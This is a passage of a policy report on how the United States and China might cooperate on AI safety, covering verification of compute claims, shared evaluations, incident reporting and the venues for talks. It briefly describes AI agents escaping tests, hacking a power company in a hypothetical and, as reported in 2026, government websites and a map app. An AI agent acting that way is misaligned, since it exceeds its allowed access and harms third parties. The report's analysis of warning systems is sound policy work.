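Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, offer a way to decide what such a session could safely cover. They ask whether cooperation would:

- advance the most capable AI systems worldwide
- help the rival improve its own systems relative to one's own
- reveal other national secrets
- give the rival an opportunity to do harm, such as planting a backdoor in shared software

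Bucknall and colleagues consider it easier to cooperate on shared protocols and verification research than on shared infrastructure or evaluations. Verification here means checking a claim someone has already made. A developer might declare how much computing power it used to train a model, and a device in the data centre could confirm the figure without revealing the model. Developing such a device carries risks, because it may require detailed knowledge of the other side's chips, and one side could build in a hidden way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing it in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws.

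The Cold War offers precedents. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock that prevents unauthorised nuclear detonations. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Under the later Open Skies Treaty, countries let others fly over their territory using certified sensors with a fixed resolution. In both cases the side sharing information knew roughly what the other would learn.

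Evaluation methods are harder to share safely, because a good testing technique can also improve a product. Telling a model to think step by step raised its scores on many tests, and some developers later built that instruction into their systems. An American tester who explained how to get the best hacking performance from a model might therefore help a Chinese developer build a model that is better at hacking.

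Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could avoid involving secrets by working on less sensitive subjects, such as how often a model produces false or biased content. Between the United States and China, that would be one of the hardest subjects politically, because the two governments disagree about what counts as false. It would be easier to start with spelling, arithmetic or how well a model follows a user's instructions.

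The paper covers only the risks of cooperation and leaves the benefits for later research. It also predates the incidents of 2026, which made a warning system more valuable.

### A protocol, a test set and an incident report

The ratings below apply Bucknall and colleagues' tests to three things the new dialogue might try to produce. The ratings are this report's judgement based on their reasoning, not scores they assigned.

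| Risk | Shared evaluation protocol | Shared dangerous-capability test set | Joint incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances AI worldwide | Very low | Low, but gives developers a target | Very low |
| Helps the rival more | Low without elicitation techniques | High | Low for a short notice, higher for full logs |
| Reveals secrets | Low | High | Medium |
| Creates a chance to do harm | Low, though each side may favour its own industry | Medium | Medium, because a report may be false |

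The Network's July guidance already contains much of what a shared protocol would include, so China would learn few secrets. The two countries could try the protocol on an open-weight model and a public set of mathematics problems, so neither would have to hand over an unreleased model. Each would run the test on its own computers, and they would then compare logs, as in the Network's pilot.

This would make the two countries' methods easier to compare, but it wouldn't let either country check the other's claims about secret models. If Beijing said that an unreleased Chinese model had solved 5% of a set of biology tasks, Washington would still have to trust Beijing's account of the model, the tasks and the score.

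A shared set of dangerous tasks fails the tests most clearly. The questions would give away secrets, and each side could use them to measure its progress towards a model that can, for example, help make pathogens more dangerous. Running the questions in a secure enclave would reduce the exposure, but China would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the best-known makers of such processors are American. It would be safer for each side to keep its questions private and exchange only a general account of how it writes and checks them.

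Incident reporting falls between these two. Imagine that an American company's agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company. A useful first warning would need only a few facts:

1. when the activity began and which systems it affected
2. whether the developer has stopped it
3. what the other side should disconnect or check
4. whom to call for more information

The warning could leave out the model's weights, the prompts and the exact method of attack. Its main purpose would be to stop Beijing from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack. But a government could use the channel to pass off a real attack as an accident, and the other side would need evidence to tell which it was. Detailed logs might supply that evidence, though they could reveal an unfixed weakness. The two governments would therefore do better to agree in advance on what a short first notice should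 contain and which details may follow later.

The bigger obstacle may be getting anyone to report incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Chinese laboratories are afraid to reveal things that might hurt their reputation. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reports that security researchers in October detected a "fleet" of agents linked to Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent acknowledged some unintended browsing but said that it had found no deliberate targeting and that the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models. A useful reporting system would have to specify whether a case like this must be reported, and who reports it when one company runs the agent and another built the model.

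Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium also sees a risk that Beijing might withhold information after a serious incident, citing its handling of COVID-19 on the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. American reporting is not automatic either, since companies notify their own government voluntarily.

### Where cooperation could take place

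China could join the Network, which already has working methods and shared software. When CnAISDA launched, DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) described it as China's attempt to be included in international discussions of AI safety. CnAISDA says it wants to cooperate more closely with safety institutes around the world, but no member of the Network seems to have formally proposed admitting it.

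CnAISDA doesn't test models, but that isn't a very persuasive reason to deny China membership, because Kenya and Australia joined without a dedicated institute and China could send testers from CAICT. Lack of trust is a better reason. Members that now share code and transcripts might share less with China present, and the US government says it takes part partly to "counter authoritarian influence". A compromise would be to invite a Chinese laboratory to a single test of an open-weight model, without giving China membership or access to other work.

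Both presidents support a separate bilateral channel. McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing won't negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommends narrow talks combined with maximum pressure through export controls. Chan also thinks a grand bargain is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. But an incident channel needs less good faith than a treaty, since each side has its own reasons to avoid a crisis caused by a runaway agent. The November summit also showed that pressure need not prevent talks. The Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips on 16 November, and Xi still welcomed Trump two days later, though the talks produced few details.

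A bilateral channel also excludes other countries. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. A warning system between the United States and China would not have helped Australia.

The UN offers the widest membership. Its scientific panel on AI has two Chinese members, and Finlay has proposed linking the panel with the Network's institutes. An expert committee of the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-backed organisation, has gone further, proposing a UN-centred system with cross-border evaluations, early warning and emergency response. Bucknall and colleagues consider reviewing published research one of the safer forms of cooperation, and 30 countries, including the United States and China, took part in an earlier report that did this. The UN panel is much less suited to testing frontier models, because its members are researchers who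 cannot demand access to them.

In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Geopolitechs' commentary *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that it will replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for international work on AI safety and will also represent China's allies. It could give a voice to developing countries, few of which belong to the Network. Critics of Chinese censorship have reason to worry that it would also spread China's content rules. Limiting its testing work to technical matters on which members agree would be one way to address that concern.

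Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A day later, he announced guardrails that he and Xi would agree on between "the two of us". The two positions are compatible because the United States can't be outvoted in a bilateral deal.

The American companies want broader coordination. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to pace its progress and for governments to cooperate globally, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier development needed pacing. The US and Chinese governments both rejected the idea. China Daily, a state newspaper, called it a "self-serving bid for profit". Schaefer thinks China takes AI risks seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Even if the two governments changed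 their minds, each would need to confirm that the other had slowed down. That would require methods for verifying computing use, which Bucknall and colleagues consider among the safer things for rivals to develop together.
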